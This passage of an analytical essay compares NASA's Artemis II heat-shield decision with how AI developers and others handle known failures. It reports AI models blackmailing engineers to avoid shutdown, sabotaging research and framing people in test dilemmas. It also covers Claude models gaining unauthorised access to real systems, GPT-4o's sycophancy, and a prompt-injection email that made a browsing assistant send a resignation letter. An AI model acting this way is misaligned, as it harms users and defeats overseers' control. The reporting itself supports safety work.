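Confident guessing is the best understood of the failures considered here. Developers can measure it, reproduce it and point to a cause they can change, though nobody has determined how much that cause contributes. They can also predict roughly where it will happen, since it is more likely with rare facts than with famous ones. Predictions of how often the next model will do it are less reliable. The rate almost tripled between two Google models released a month apart.

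### Misbehaviour that training removes only in some settings

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that in fictional dilemmas AI models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behaviour out of some of Anthropic's older models and checked whether the improvement carried over to other situations.

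Their main test used three kinds of fictional dilemma, in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the harmful option 22% of the time. The researchers generated many dilemmas that closely resembled the test and trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined to do harm, but the rate fell only to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data.

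A very different set of examples did just as well. In these, a user has a dilemma and asks for advice, while the AI itself faces no temptation. The AI gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. This set contained 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 85 million in the largest set of test-like examples.

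The two methods did equally well on the test but not on Anthropic's automated audits, which check for misbehaviour in a much wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on audits separate from the training, while the model trained to give advice did best overall. Anthropic saw something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model it had trained on test-like dilemmas. The model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

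A fix of this kind can be worse than no fix, because it removes the warning and leaves the problem. NASA would have been in the same position if it had found a treatment that got Avcoat samples through the recreated Artemis I test but left the capsule's heat shield just as impermeable to gas. Anyone who saw only the test results would think the failure was gone, even if the model could not recognise that it was being tested.

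Kutasov and colleagues also looked for the cause. They considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, and whether it was a side effect of training for other skills. They concluded that the main problem was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the dilemmas had the model working on its own with software tools. They suspect that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on patterns from pretraining, including those in science fiction where AIs behave badly.

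Several results fit this idea. Claude Sonnet 4 did more harm in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety training also helped, even though the model never needed the tools. The two training results count towards an explanation because changing the training changed the behaviour. But the researchers say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work, and that this limits their ability to predict what will happen in new settings.

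Other groups have had mixed results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI systems devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the failures they targeted, and the improvement carried over to a test not used in training, to audits with longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. This is the best evidence that training can fix more than the cases it uses. But it applies to failures that already have good public tests, which a developer facing a new kind of misbehaviour does not have.

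OpenAI got weaker results from training on documents. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI researchers trained a model on documents about badly behaved AIs. Its behaviour got worse on tests that resembled the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training and did not carry over to more realistic tests. Documents about well-behaved AIs made no substantial difference on those realistic tests either. At Anthropic, by contrast, the benefits of such documents survived later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that earlier training can also change the effect of later training. Two models given identical training in good behaviour could end up with different values if they had first trained on different documents about their intended behaviour.

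These experiments used different models, documents and tests, so their results do not contradict one another, but they make it hard to predict which training will carry over to which situations. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developer intends, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was writing from inside Anthropic seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, so the methods in that paper evidently had not solved the problem.

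This failure is harder to deal with in a release decision than confident guessing. A developer that knows its model guesses about obscure facts can at least warn people not to rely on it for them. But if training has removed misbehaviour from only some settings, and nobody knows which ones, the developer cannot say which settings to avoid.

### What interpretability has explained so far

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might supply the missing explanations. Its researchers have one advantage over NASA's engineers, who got their best evidence, the undamaged permeable patches, by luck. Interpretability researchers can change one component inside a model and nothing else, then run the same question again.

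Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, explained a small, odd failure in an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 questions they gave it, each with two possible answers. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The model often picked the wrong option instead of refusing to answer. The researchers traced this to an internal signal associated with refusal, which reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing that signal alone raised accuracy to 93%.

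The evidence for this one behaviour is arguably as strong as the evidence from the heat shield's permeable patches, because most of the failure went away when the researchers changed a single thing. But they describe the work as preliminary, and it concerns two-choice questions in a model that is now long outdated. It does not show whether the same signal makes the model withhold information in ordinary conversation.

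Explanations of more serious failures still fall some way short of this standard. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. It had switched off some safeguards for the tests, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment let the models reach the internet. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two problems in the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Poor security is a cause that people can correct, but the other two are closer to descriptions. Knowing that a model did harm because it is willing to do harm does not help anyone decide what to change, just as blaming "a tendency to crack" would not have helped NASA. Anthropic was still investigating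 at the time and planned an independent review.

Lindsey says that incidents like these are one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now spends more of its time finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and less on its earlier goal of understanding models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a similar turn towards practical problems by Google DeepMind's team in December 2025. The work is also becoming more urgent. Investigators often start with the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing its reasoning out. Without that record, investigators have less evidence to work from, much as engineers would if a heat shield flew without temperature sensors.

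Researchers disagree about how close they are to reading a large model directly. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a model with a single layer, while large models have many. Even when researchers know what each component represents, many connections between components look important but do nothing useful, or even do harm. Cammarata is far more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, the basic units of these networks, in models with up to trillions of adjustable numbers. Even if he is right, knowing what the neurons respond to is only a first step toward explaining a failure, just as NASA knew what Avcoat was made of long before it knew why the shield had cracked.

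Some tools are already useful for suggesting causes. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, a review of recent research, recommends a tool that draws on models' ability to report on their own internal states, provided that researchers check its suggestions independently. The permeable patches were convincing evidence partly because NASA had identified them before the flight. An equally strong check for AI would be to examine a model's internal workings and predict which situations will make it misbehave and which won't, before running it in both.

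## Choosing a new reentry path over a new heat shield

The Artemis I heat shield cracked because too little of the gas inside it could escape. NASA could prevent a repeat by changing the material, as Kshatriya told reporters in December 2024, or by changing the reentry conditions. It decided to fly the four Artemis II astronauts home on a new reentry path and to use a new material for crews returning from later landings.

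### The options in 2024

Replacing the Artemis II shield with a new design would have delayed the mission by 18 months or more, according to Spaceflight Now. One reason was that the existing shield was already on the capsule, as NASA explains in its *FAQ* about the decision. But workers had attached it in June 2023, six months after Artemis I landed and three months after Howard Hu, who manages the Orion programme, told reporters about the char loss. NASA had chosen to assemble the capsule during the investigation to protect the schedule. That choice made it harder to act on whatever the investigation found.

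A more permeable shield would have removed the part of the cause that NASA understood best, but it would also have been new. NASA told CNN in a statement that changing how it makes Avcoat blocks brings its own uncertainty (Wattles, *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home*). This is a serious argument, because NASA's last big change to the shield, from honeycomb to blocks, had led to the char loss. Unless NASA also added a test flight, the first people to return from the Moon behind the new material would have relied on ground tests, just as the Artemis II crew did.

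Camarda and Pope wanted NASA to fly without a crew first. That flight would have tested the shield's safety margin on the new path, letting engineers measure the damage before anyone's life depended on it. NASA gave no reason for rejecting this option in its announcement, its account of the investigation or its FAQ. In its January 2026 statement to CNN, NASA said it had "considered all aspects" of the decision.

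There are some likely reasons, though NASA has not confirmed them. The rocket's upper stage came from an older rocket that had been out of production for years, and The Space Review reports that no more stages were available to convert. An extra flight would therefore probably have used up a stage meant for a later crew. NASA could instead have flown Artemis II without a crew, but NASA OIG notes that the mission was the only crewed test planned before a Moon landing. Artemis I had not carried all of the life-support equipment, some of which can be tested properly only with people aboard.

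NASA would also have learned less from an uncrewed flight than it first appears. It had only one finished capsule with the old type of shield, and was already changing how it made the next shield. If that capsule had flown without a crew and its shield had done well, the next crew would still have flown behind a different material on a different path. The flight would have provided valuable support for NASA's explanation of the char loss, but it would not have tested the shield that the crew was going to use. To do that, NASA would have had to fly the new shield without a crew, accepting the cost of both a replacement shield and an extra flight.

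Keeping the shield and changing the path was the quickest option, though NASA still moved the launch from September 2025 to April 2026, partly because of problems with the capsule's batteries and life support. The evidence for the new path came from laboratory tests and models, and its first full test would have four people aboard. Asked why NASA had not replaced the shield, Pam Melroy, who oversaw the investigation as NASA's deputy administrator, told CNN that programme managers sometimes have to trade cost, schedule and performance against one another.

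### From skip entry to lofted entry

On both paths the capsule heats up, climbs, and heats up again on its final descent. The main difference is how high it climbs. Artemis I rose back out of the atmosphere. Rick Henfling, the flight director in charge of reentry, said Artemis II would not go as high and that the skip would "just be a loft".

The shorter, shallower rise should help in two ways. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that during the lull the shield makes 40 units of gas a second and 10 escape. A 200-second lull leaves 6,000 units inside, and a 100-second lull leaves 3,000. A capsule that stays lower also stays hotter, so its char keeps growing and lets more gas through. If the shield now makes gas faster, at 70 units a second, but 65 escape, only 500 units are left inside after 100 seconds.

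NASA has described the new path as both steeper and more gradual. It told CNN that the capsule would come down at a steeper angle to spend less time at peak heating. Henfling told Krishna that the entry would be "more of a gradual" one. He was explaining why Orion did not need such a pronounced skip, so he probably meant that the path would rise and fall less, which is compatible with a steeper descent overall.

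Marín writes that NASA meant to cut the shield's exposure to high temperatures from 20 minutes to 13, but these figures probably cover the whole of each descent, and the shield was probably very hot for a shorter time on both flights. Scientific American's preview of the landing gave 13 minutes for the whole descent, including the time under parachutes. By its timeline, the capsule would already be flying slower than sound after about nine minutes, when the intense heating is long over.

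There are also several figures for distance:

- Orion's full range of 5,524 miles is what the capsule is capable of with a skip entry, not what it flew on Artemis I.
- Kshatriya gave 1,775 nautical miles, or about 2,040 ordinary miles, as the limit for Artemis II. He measured it from the point where the capsule meets the atmosphere to the point where the air stops heating it. He joked that he had wanted 1,776, to mark the country's 250th anniversary, but the engineers refused.
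- Scientific American's preview gave 1,701 nautical miles, or about 1,960 miles, as the planned distance to splashdown.

The last two figures are roughly comparable despite their different end points, because a capsule under parachutes comes almost straight down. NASA therefore appears to have planned to land about 4% short of its limit. That limit is just over a third of Orion's full range and only about 300 miles farther than an Apollo capsule could fly, so for this flight NASA gave up most of the extra range that the skip entry had provided.

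### The price of the new path

Because Orion could not fly as far, it had less room to steer around bad weather near the landing site. NASA also had fewer chances to launch, because the capsule still had to come down off San Diego and could now reach that spot only if it arrived from the Moon at the right time. Kshatriya said this removed about half of each launch window, according to The Space Review. SpacePolicyOnline's *More Delays* (2024) adds that NASA expected a less precise landing. The skip entry had been very accurate on Artemis I, when Orion splashed down 2.1 nautical miles from the recovery ship.

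Most of these drawbacks are inconveniences, but a shorter range can also reduce safety. *Orion Artemis I Entry Performance*, a NASA paper, lists a wider range of survivable return paths among the benefits of the skip entry. A capsule that comes back from the Moon slightly off course has more ways to correct the error if it can fly farther. NASA was therefore giving up some protection against an off-course return to get more protection against heat-shield failure.

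The new path also exposed the shield to higher sustained heating. The capsule has to lose the same amount of energy on either path, so it must lose it faster in a shorter descent. Descending in 13 minutes instead of 20 raises the average rate by about 50%. NASA's engineers wanted the extra heat because it keeps the char growing and permeable. Stronger heating would be an odd remedy for most heat shields, and under most theories of why one might fail.

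### A remedy that depends on the diagnosis

This made the decision depend unusually heavily on what had caused the char loss. A more permeable shield and a lofted entry both address the problem NASA described, but they would have performed very differently if NASA had been wrong about the cause.

| If the main cause of the char loss was | A more permeable shield | A lofted entry |
|---|---|---|
| gas trapped while the heating eased | should help | should help |
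| gas trapped even under strong heating | should help | might help little, or do harm |
| cracks from moisture absorbed before launch | might help, by letting steam out | would probably help little |
| too much heat | would probably not help | could do harm |

The evidence that permeability mattered was even stronger than NASA's announcement showed. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who served on the independent review team, told CNN that about 6% of the Artemis I shield's surface was permeable. At that percentage, 100 randomly placed holes would have about a 0.2% chance of all missing the permeable areas. But this evidence concerns the material, and a new path would help only if NASA was also right about the lull in heating.

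The new path also had to make up for a worse shield. Olivas confirmed Camarda's claim that the Artemis II shield was less permeable than the Artemis I shield, and had no permeable areas. NASA had made this change before Artemis I flew because, Krishna reports, it made the bond between the shield and the capsule easier to test. The new shield therefore lacked the permeable part of the old one, which was the only part that had come through undamaged.

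NASA engineers checked the theory with laboratory tests of a path with a shorter climb and found that the Avcoat could vent its gas throughout, according to Spaceflight Now. The tests filled the worst gap in the earlier testing, which had left out the mild heating. But they used only samples, and NASA did not expect the new path to fix the problem completely. Hu said before the landing that the shield might lose some char, though not on the scale of Artemis I, and Olivas said it would crack.

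In May 2024, before NASA chose a remedy, NASA OIG warned that a different reentry path could put the heat shield under more stress and worsen the char loss, or introduce new failures. It applied the same caution to a redesigned shield. It argued that NASA could not be sure any remedy would reduce the danger to the crew until it understood what else the remedy would change.

The capsule's separation bolts show how this could happen. Four bolts connect the capsule to the module that carries its engine and supplies, and their ends sit in the heat shield, surrounded by Avcoat. On Artemis I, three of the four melted and eroded more than NASA expected. If a bolt melts too far, hot gas can get behind the shield and break up the capsule. NASA found an error in the model it had used to predict the melting, and the corrected prediction exceeded what Orion's design could tolerate. NASA made small changes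 to the bolts and added insulation around them, but it could not finish assessing the bolts until it knew how the Avcoat would behave.

A path that suited the Avcoat might therefore have been bad for the bolts. NASA had considered changing the path partly to reduce the heating on the bolts, but the lofted entry increased the sustained heating of the shield around them. However, Marín reports that inspectors found none of the earlier wear around the bolts after Artemis II.

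Camarda objected to working around a fault instead of fixing it. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* he points out that after the Challenger accident, to which cold weather contributed, NASA could have kept the faulty booster joint and launched only on warm days, but it redesigned the joint instead. He also argues that without a validated way to predict when char will break off, NASA could not know that a new path would reduce the risk.

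The comparison with launching the shuttle only on warm days is good, but it leaves out two differences. The Challenger joint had already killed a crew, whereas the Artemis I shield had kept the cabin safe even on the path that damaged it. A warm-day rule also works only if managers obey it every time a launch is late and the morning is cold, but NASA could write the new reentry path into the flight plan. NASA gave up half of its launch opportunities to make sure the capsule could follow that path.

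Orion had another known fault that NASA handled by changing how it operated the spacecraft. On Artemis I, devices similar to circuit breakers opened 24 times without a command, which engineers traced to radiation. For Artemis II, NASA changed the software and trained the crew to restore power, but it had no proven permanent repair for the hardware. NASA OIG wrote that the Orion programme had accepted the resulting greater risk of losing power, and with it propulsion or cabin pressure. The crew could respond if this workaround failed, whereas nobody could repair the heat shield during reentry.

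### Better Avcoat for later crews

Critics could argue that NASA would not be replacing the shield's material on its next capsules if it were good enough for Artemis II. Pope told Scientific American that NASA knew there was an added risk and knew how to deal with it, because Artemis III was going to have a different shield. He thought NASA had not used the better shield on Artemis II because it would have caused further delay.

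NASA answered that tests and analysis showed the existing shield would keep the crew safe on the new path. It said the same workaround would not work for crews returning from a Moon landing, because they would still need the skip entry. It also argued that a new manufacturing process carries risks too. The main change in that process, according to its statement to CNN, is how much Avcoat workers load into the mould for each block. When NASA announced its decision in December 2024, it was already making more permeable blocks in New Orleans but had not finished the tests needed to qualify them for flight.

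The answer explains why NASA could treat the two missions differently, and it rebuts the simplest version of the criticism, because an engineer can improve a design for harder conditions without admitting that the old one is unsafe in easier conditions. But Pope's narrower complaint was that NASA could have had a lower risk if it had been willing to wait, and Melroy came close to agreeing with him in her remark about trading cost and schedule. The wait would have been worthwhile only if it removed enough risk, and nobody could measure that for a material that had not flown.

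### Why Starliner came home empty

NASA had made a more cautious decision a few months earlier, under the same administrator, Bill Nelson. In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. As it approached the station, several of the small thrusters that steer it failed, though most later recovered. Ground tests suggested that heat had made a seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant. Boeing was confident that the capsule could bring its crew home, but on 24 August NASA decided to bring it back empty. It landed safely in New Mexico two weeks later.

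Like the heat shield, the thrusters had a known failure with a plausible physical cause that engineers had partly reproduced on the ground. When NASA announced its decision not to trust them with a crew, it said that too much uncertainty remained and that its experts disagreed. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew program, said the uncertainty was in predicting how the thrusters would perform on the way home.

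By NASA's account of the heat-shield investigation, it had predictions it trusted and a unanimous team for Orion, but neither for Starliner. But Camarda told Krishna that the culture behind the shuttle disasters and Starliner's problems had also led to the wrong decision on Artemis II.

The astronauts on the space station could also wait there for seats on a SpaceX capsule, which brought them home in March 2025. Once Artemis II had left for the Moon, its crew had no second capsule and no station to wait in, which is a reason to demand more confidence in Orion's shield than in Starliner's thrusters. Their only safe alternative was to stay on the ground until NASA had a better shield, and NASA could choose that only before launch.

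## Limiting an AI system's use when the failure remains

On Artemis II, NASA left a faulty heat shield in place and kept it away from the conditions that had damaged the Artemis I shield. An AI developer does the same when it leaves a known failure in a system and sets operating limits. It can keep the system off certain roads, give it a short list of permitted actions, withhold the user's passwords from it, or let only a few people use it at first. This works better when the operator controls more of the conditions. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, decides where its cars drive, but OpenAI can't decide what hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT.

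### Waymo's cars and closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. The following spring its cars started driving into freeway construction zones, as Waymo reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. In April six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation dealt with closures. Then on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where work was going on, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

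In June Waymo decided on a recall, which for a driverless car can mean just a software update. Waymo told the regulator that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zones, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The new software addressed both problems and made a car slow down if it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and passenger rides on them resumed gradually from late July, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

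The repair did not prevent further failures. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's later recall documents list eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It cited three cars that had entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another that had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department acted because cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions.

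Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The first concerned intersections where a police officer directs traffic, and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly blocked from view. Waymo had finished the software update for this recall on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The second concerned closed freeway lanes and still had no fix when Rivers wrote on 30 November. Waymo's remedy is to keep its cars off freeways until it has one.

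Keeping the cars off freeways altogether is a much better limit than the one Waymo tried in between. From late June the cars could use freeways but had to keep out of construction zones. Waymo could tell them about planned closures in advance, but a car had to recognise any other closure for itself, which it did badly. A limit that relies on a faulty ability is no more reliable than that ability. To stay off freeways, a car needs only a map that shows which roads are freeways. However, this limit also rules out all the freeway driving that would have gone well.

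### The crash record and the closed lanes

Despite these incidents, Waymo has a strong safety record. It reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo estimates that average human drivers in the same places have 3.77. At those rates, its cars had about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody, the reduction was 95%.

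The comparison involves some judgement because human drivers do not report every crash. Waymo raised the human rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74%. The reduction also varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which covered crashes more generally and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. These figures make it hard to argue that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers on city streets.

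But they provide almost no evidence about closed freeway lanes. The human rates leave out freeways. Waymo also reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, so a comparison of crashes would count them as miles driven without a crash, even if a car sped through a construction zone and missed the workers by luck. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised a further problem with Sataua: Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles describe a system that is no longer on the road.

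Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough before it releases each version, and it sets out the argument in a "safety case", which closely resembles NASA's flight rationale. It does not base that judgement on the comparison, but uses the crash record afterwards to check whether the process worked.

An operating limit is easier to justify when it confines a system to conditions in which people have already watched it work. Waymo's record supports its choice of limit, because when it took its cars off freeways, it moved their trips to city streets, where it already had a great deal of direct experience and something close to a tested margin. NASA instead chose a path that Orion had never flown.

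### Limits compared with repairs

Waymo had already used an operating limit as a stopgap for another fault. It reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads a car might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, even after detecting that the lane might be impassable. While it worked on a permanent remedy, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps. According to NHTSA, every affected car had these changes by 20 April. This limit also avoids relying on the faulty reaction. Somebody can check a forecast and keep the cars away, though a road can also flood with little warning.

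School buses are harder to avoid because they use the same streets as Waymo's passengers. In December 2025 Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that some of its cars had stopped or begun to stop for a school bus, then driven on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo changed the software and said all the affected cars had the update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

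Waymo's June repair for construction zones failed to keep its cars out of them, and its repair for school buses may have failed too. The ban on freeway driving does not depend on improving the car's judgement, which is a good reason to prefer a limit to a repair that nobody has tested thoroughly. But a limit protects people only while it lasts, and a company with paying customers will want to lift it. Before lifting the ban in California, Waymo must show the regulator that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and a good average over all driving could not show this.

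### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health has less control over conditions than Waymo, because it depends on patients to describe themselves accurately. On 5 October 2026 it began a Utah-approved pilot in which its AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the rules in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

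The short list of permitted drugs makes the AI's wrong diagnoses less harmful, though no less common. A patient who gets the wrong acne cream is usually in much less danger than one who gets the wrong heart drug. The list is also easy to enforce, because ordinary software can reject any prescription for a drug that isn't on it.

The physician's checks make the pilot a *staged release*, in which an operator starts with few users or close supervision and relaxes the limits as evidence accumulates. In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, the physician can only find it afterwards and contact the patient. In the third, nobody may review it, though a mistake the AI keeps making should eventually turn up in a sample.

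The thresholds of 100 and 500 are reasonable for finding common mistakes but less useful for rare ones. If a mistake affects one patient in 1,000, there is about a 60% chance that it will affect none of the first 500. A physician who reviews only the record would also miss some mistakes. If a patient forgets to mention an allergy, for example, the physician has the same incomplete information as the AI.

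### Assistants that browse the web

A browsing assistant reads web pages and acts for its user, for example by filling in forms or answering email. Its developer can limit what the assistant does but can't control what strangers write on the pages it reads. This leaves the assistant open to prompt injection, which has no complete fix in today's models.

When OpenAI launched its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025, its head of security, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved problem. Two months later, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, OpenAI compared it to scams and said it would probably never be fully solved. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that no browsing assistant was immune to it. Both companies released their assistants anyway, with limits.

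One of OpenAI's limits is a logged-out mode, in which the assistant visits websites without access to the user's accounts. A malicious page may still fool the assistant, but it can't make the assistant send email from those accounts. Like Nolla's short list, this mode limits the damage without relying on the model's judgement. It also prevents much of what people want an assistant to do, such as deal with their email.

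If the assistant does have access to accounts, its developer can make it ask for confirmation before it buys, publishes or sends something. OpenAI's December post describes how an automated attacker, built by OpenAI to look for weaknesses, planted instructions in an email. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the assistant read the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. Almost anyone asked to confirm that letter would have cancelled it. But an attacker could ask for something that looks routine, such as forwarding a document to an unfamiliar address, and a user who has already approved 50 harmless requests that day may not read the next one carefully.

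Anthropic measured the effect of some safeguards in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), when it gave a browser extension to 1,000 users as the first stage of a release. Of 123 attacks it tried, 23.6% succeeded without the safeguards and 11.2% with them. For a smaller set of browser-specific attacks, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero. The main result came from a mode in which the assistant mostly worked without asking for permission, so it is weak evidence of how much asking users to confirm actions helps. That depends on how often real users notice a bad request, which tests of the model alone can't measure.

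By November 2025 Anthropic had reduced the attacks' success rate to about 1% with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and said that this was still a meaningful risk. Better models and filters make these assistants safer to use by lowering that rate, but how much damage a successful attack could do depends mainly on which accounts the assistant can reach.

### Withdrawing the GPT-4o update

A chatbot's developer has very little control over how people use it, but can monitor the model after release and withdraw it if something goes wrong. OpenAI had to do this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

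OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how the update had passed its checks. The usual automated tests and trials with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It later said that releasing it was the wrong decision.

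The trials with users were particularly unsuited to finding this fault because people tend to like flattery, so a model that flattered them more could do better. The update had also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which OpenAI thought had weakened the influence that had kept sycophancy in check. NASA's early arc-jet tests were similarly unsuited to finding the heat shield's fault because their heating was too strong.

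OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI could act this fast because the model ran on computers it controlled and the previous version was ready to use. The fault was also easy to notice, and users soon posted examples. A model that gave slightly worse medical advice to one group of patients might have gone unnoticed for months. Withdrawing the model also could not help somebody who had already followed its bad advice over the weekend. Even so, the ability to withdraw a model is a safeguard that NASA did not have once the capsule was on its way home.

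A developer gives up this safeguard if it publishes a model's weights, the numbers set by training. Anyone can copy the file and run the model on their own computers. The decision to release a model with a known failure is then close to final, because the developer can publish a corrected version but can't delete the copies or make people switch. It also usually can't see what people are doing with the model. Filters and monitoring that ran on the developer's servers don't come with the file, and people can train the model further to remove its refusals. A licence may forbid some uses, but the developer has to find out about a violation before it can go to court.

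### What makes a limit dependable

An operator can depend on a limit if it can enforce the limit, somebody would notice a departure from it, and nobody is trying to defeat it. The lofted entry did well on all three conditions, while limits on AI systems vary widely.

| Limit | What enforces it | How people would notice a departure | Who might try to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lofted entry | The flight plan and the capsule's guidance | Tracking during the descent | Nobody |
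| No driverless freeway rides | Waymo's control of its own cars | The location of each car | Almost nobody |
| Short list of acne treatments | Software that can reject other drugs | Prescription records | Few people, since the drugs on the list are mild |
| Browsing without logins | The browser | Activity in the user's accounts | Attackers, who would need a way around the browser |
| Confirmation before sensitive actions | The assistant and an attentive user | Often only the resulting harm | Attackers, who can disguise the request |
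| Licence terms for published weights | A court | Often nothing | Anyone who wants a forbidden use |

Attackers matter so much because they make the other two conditions harder to meet. Without attackers, a limit that works 99% of the time prevents about 99% of the harm. An attacker who finds a case where the limit fails can exploit it repeatedly and try to hide the result. A developer that expects attackers should therefore put its limits outside the model, in software that enforces them regardless of what a user tells the model.

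The system also has to remain useful under the limit. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week without using freeways. A browsing assistant that never read anything written by a stranger would be safe from prompt injection on the web, but it would be of little use because it could read almost none of the web.

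## Calculating the heat-shield margin without a full-scale test

NASA could ensure that Orion flew the lofted entry, but it also had to show that the heat shield would survive it. In January 2026, NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency had "regained margin to safety" by changing the path (Wattles, 2026, *NASA is about to send people to the moon in a spacecraft*). NASA had calculated that margin with models, and its critics objected mainly to those models.

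### What NASA had to show

NASA expected the shield to lose some char again, so it had to show that after any plausible loss, the structure under the Avcoat would stay below its temperature limit and the debris would not disable the parachutes.

An epoxy glue holds the Avcoat blocks to the structure, a shell of composite material and titanium. McGuire and Vander Kam, two engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center, give the design's maximum temperature at the glue as 260°C (500°F). Designers subtract 60 degrees to cover uncertainty about the material, so they aim to keep the glue below 200°C.

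It is hard to tell from what NASA has published how close Artemis I came to that limit. NASA's account of the investigation says the cabin temperature held steady in the mid-70s Fahrenheit (about 24°C), but it does not give the temperature at the glue, although the Avcoat contained thermometers at several depths. A cool cabin is weak evidence about the glue, because heat takes time to soak through a structure. David's report that a healthy amount of intact Avcoat remained after the flight is better evidence.

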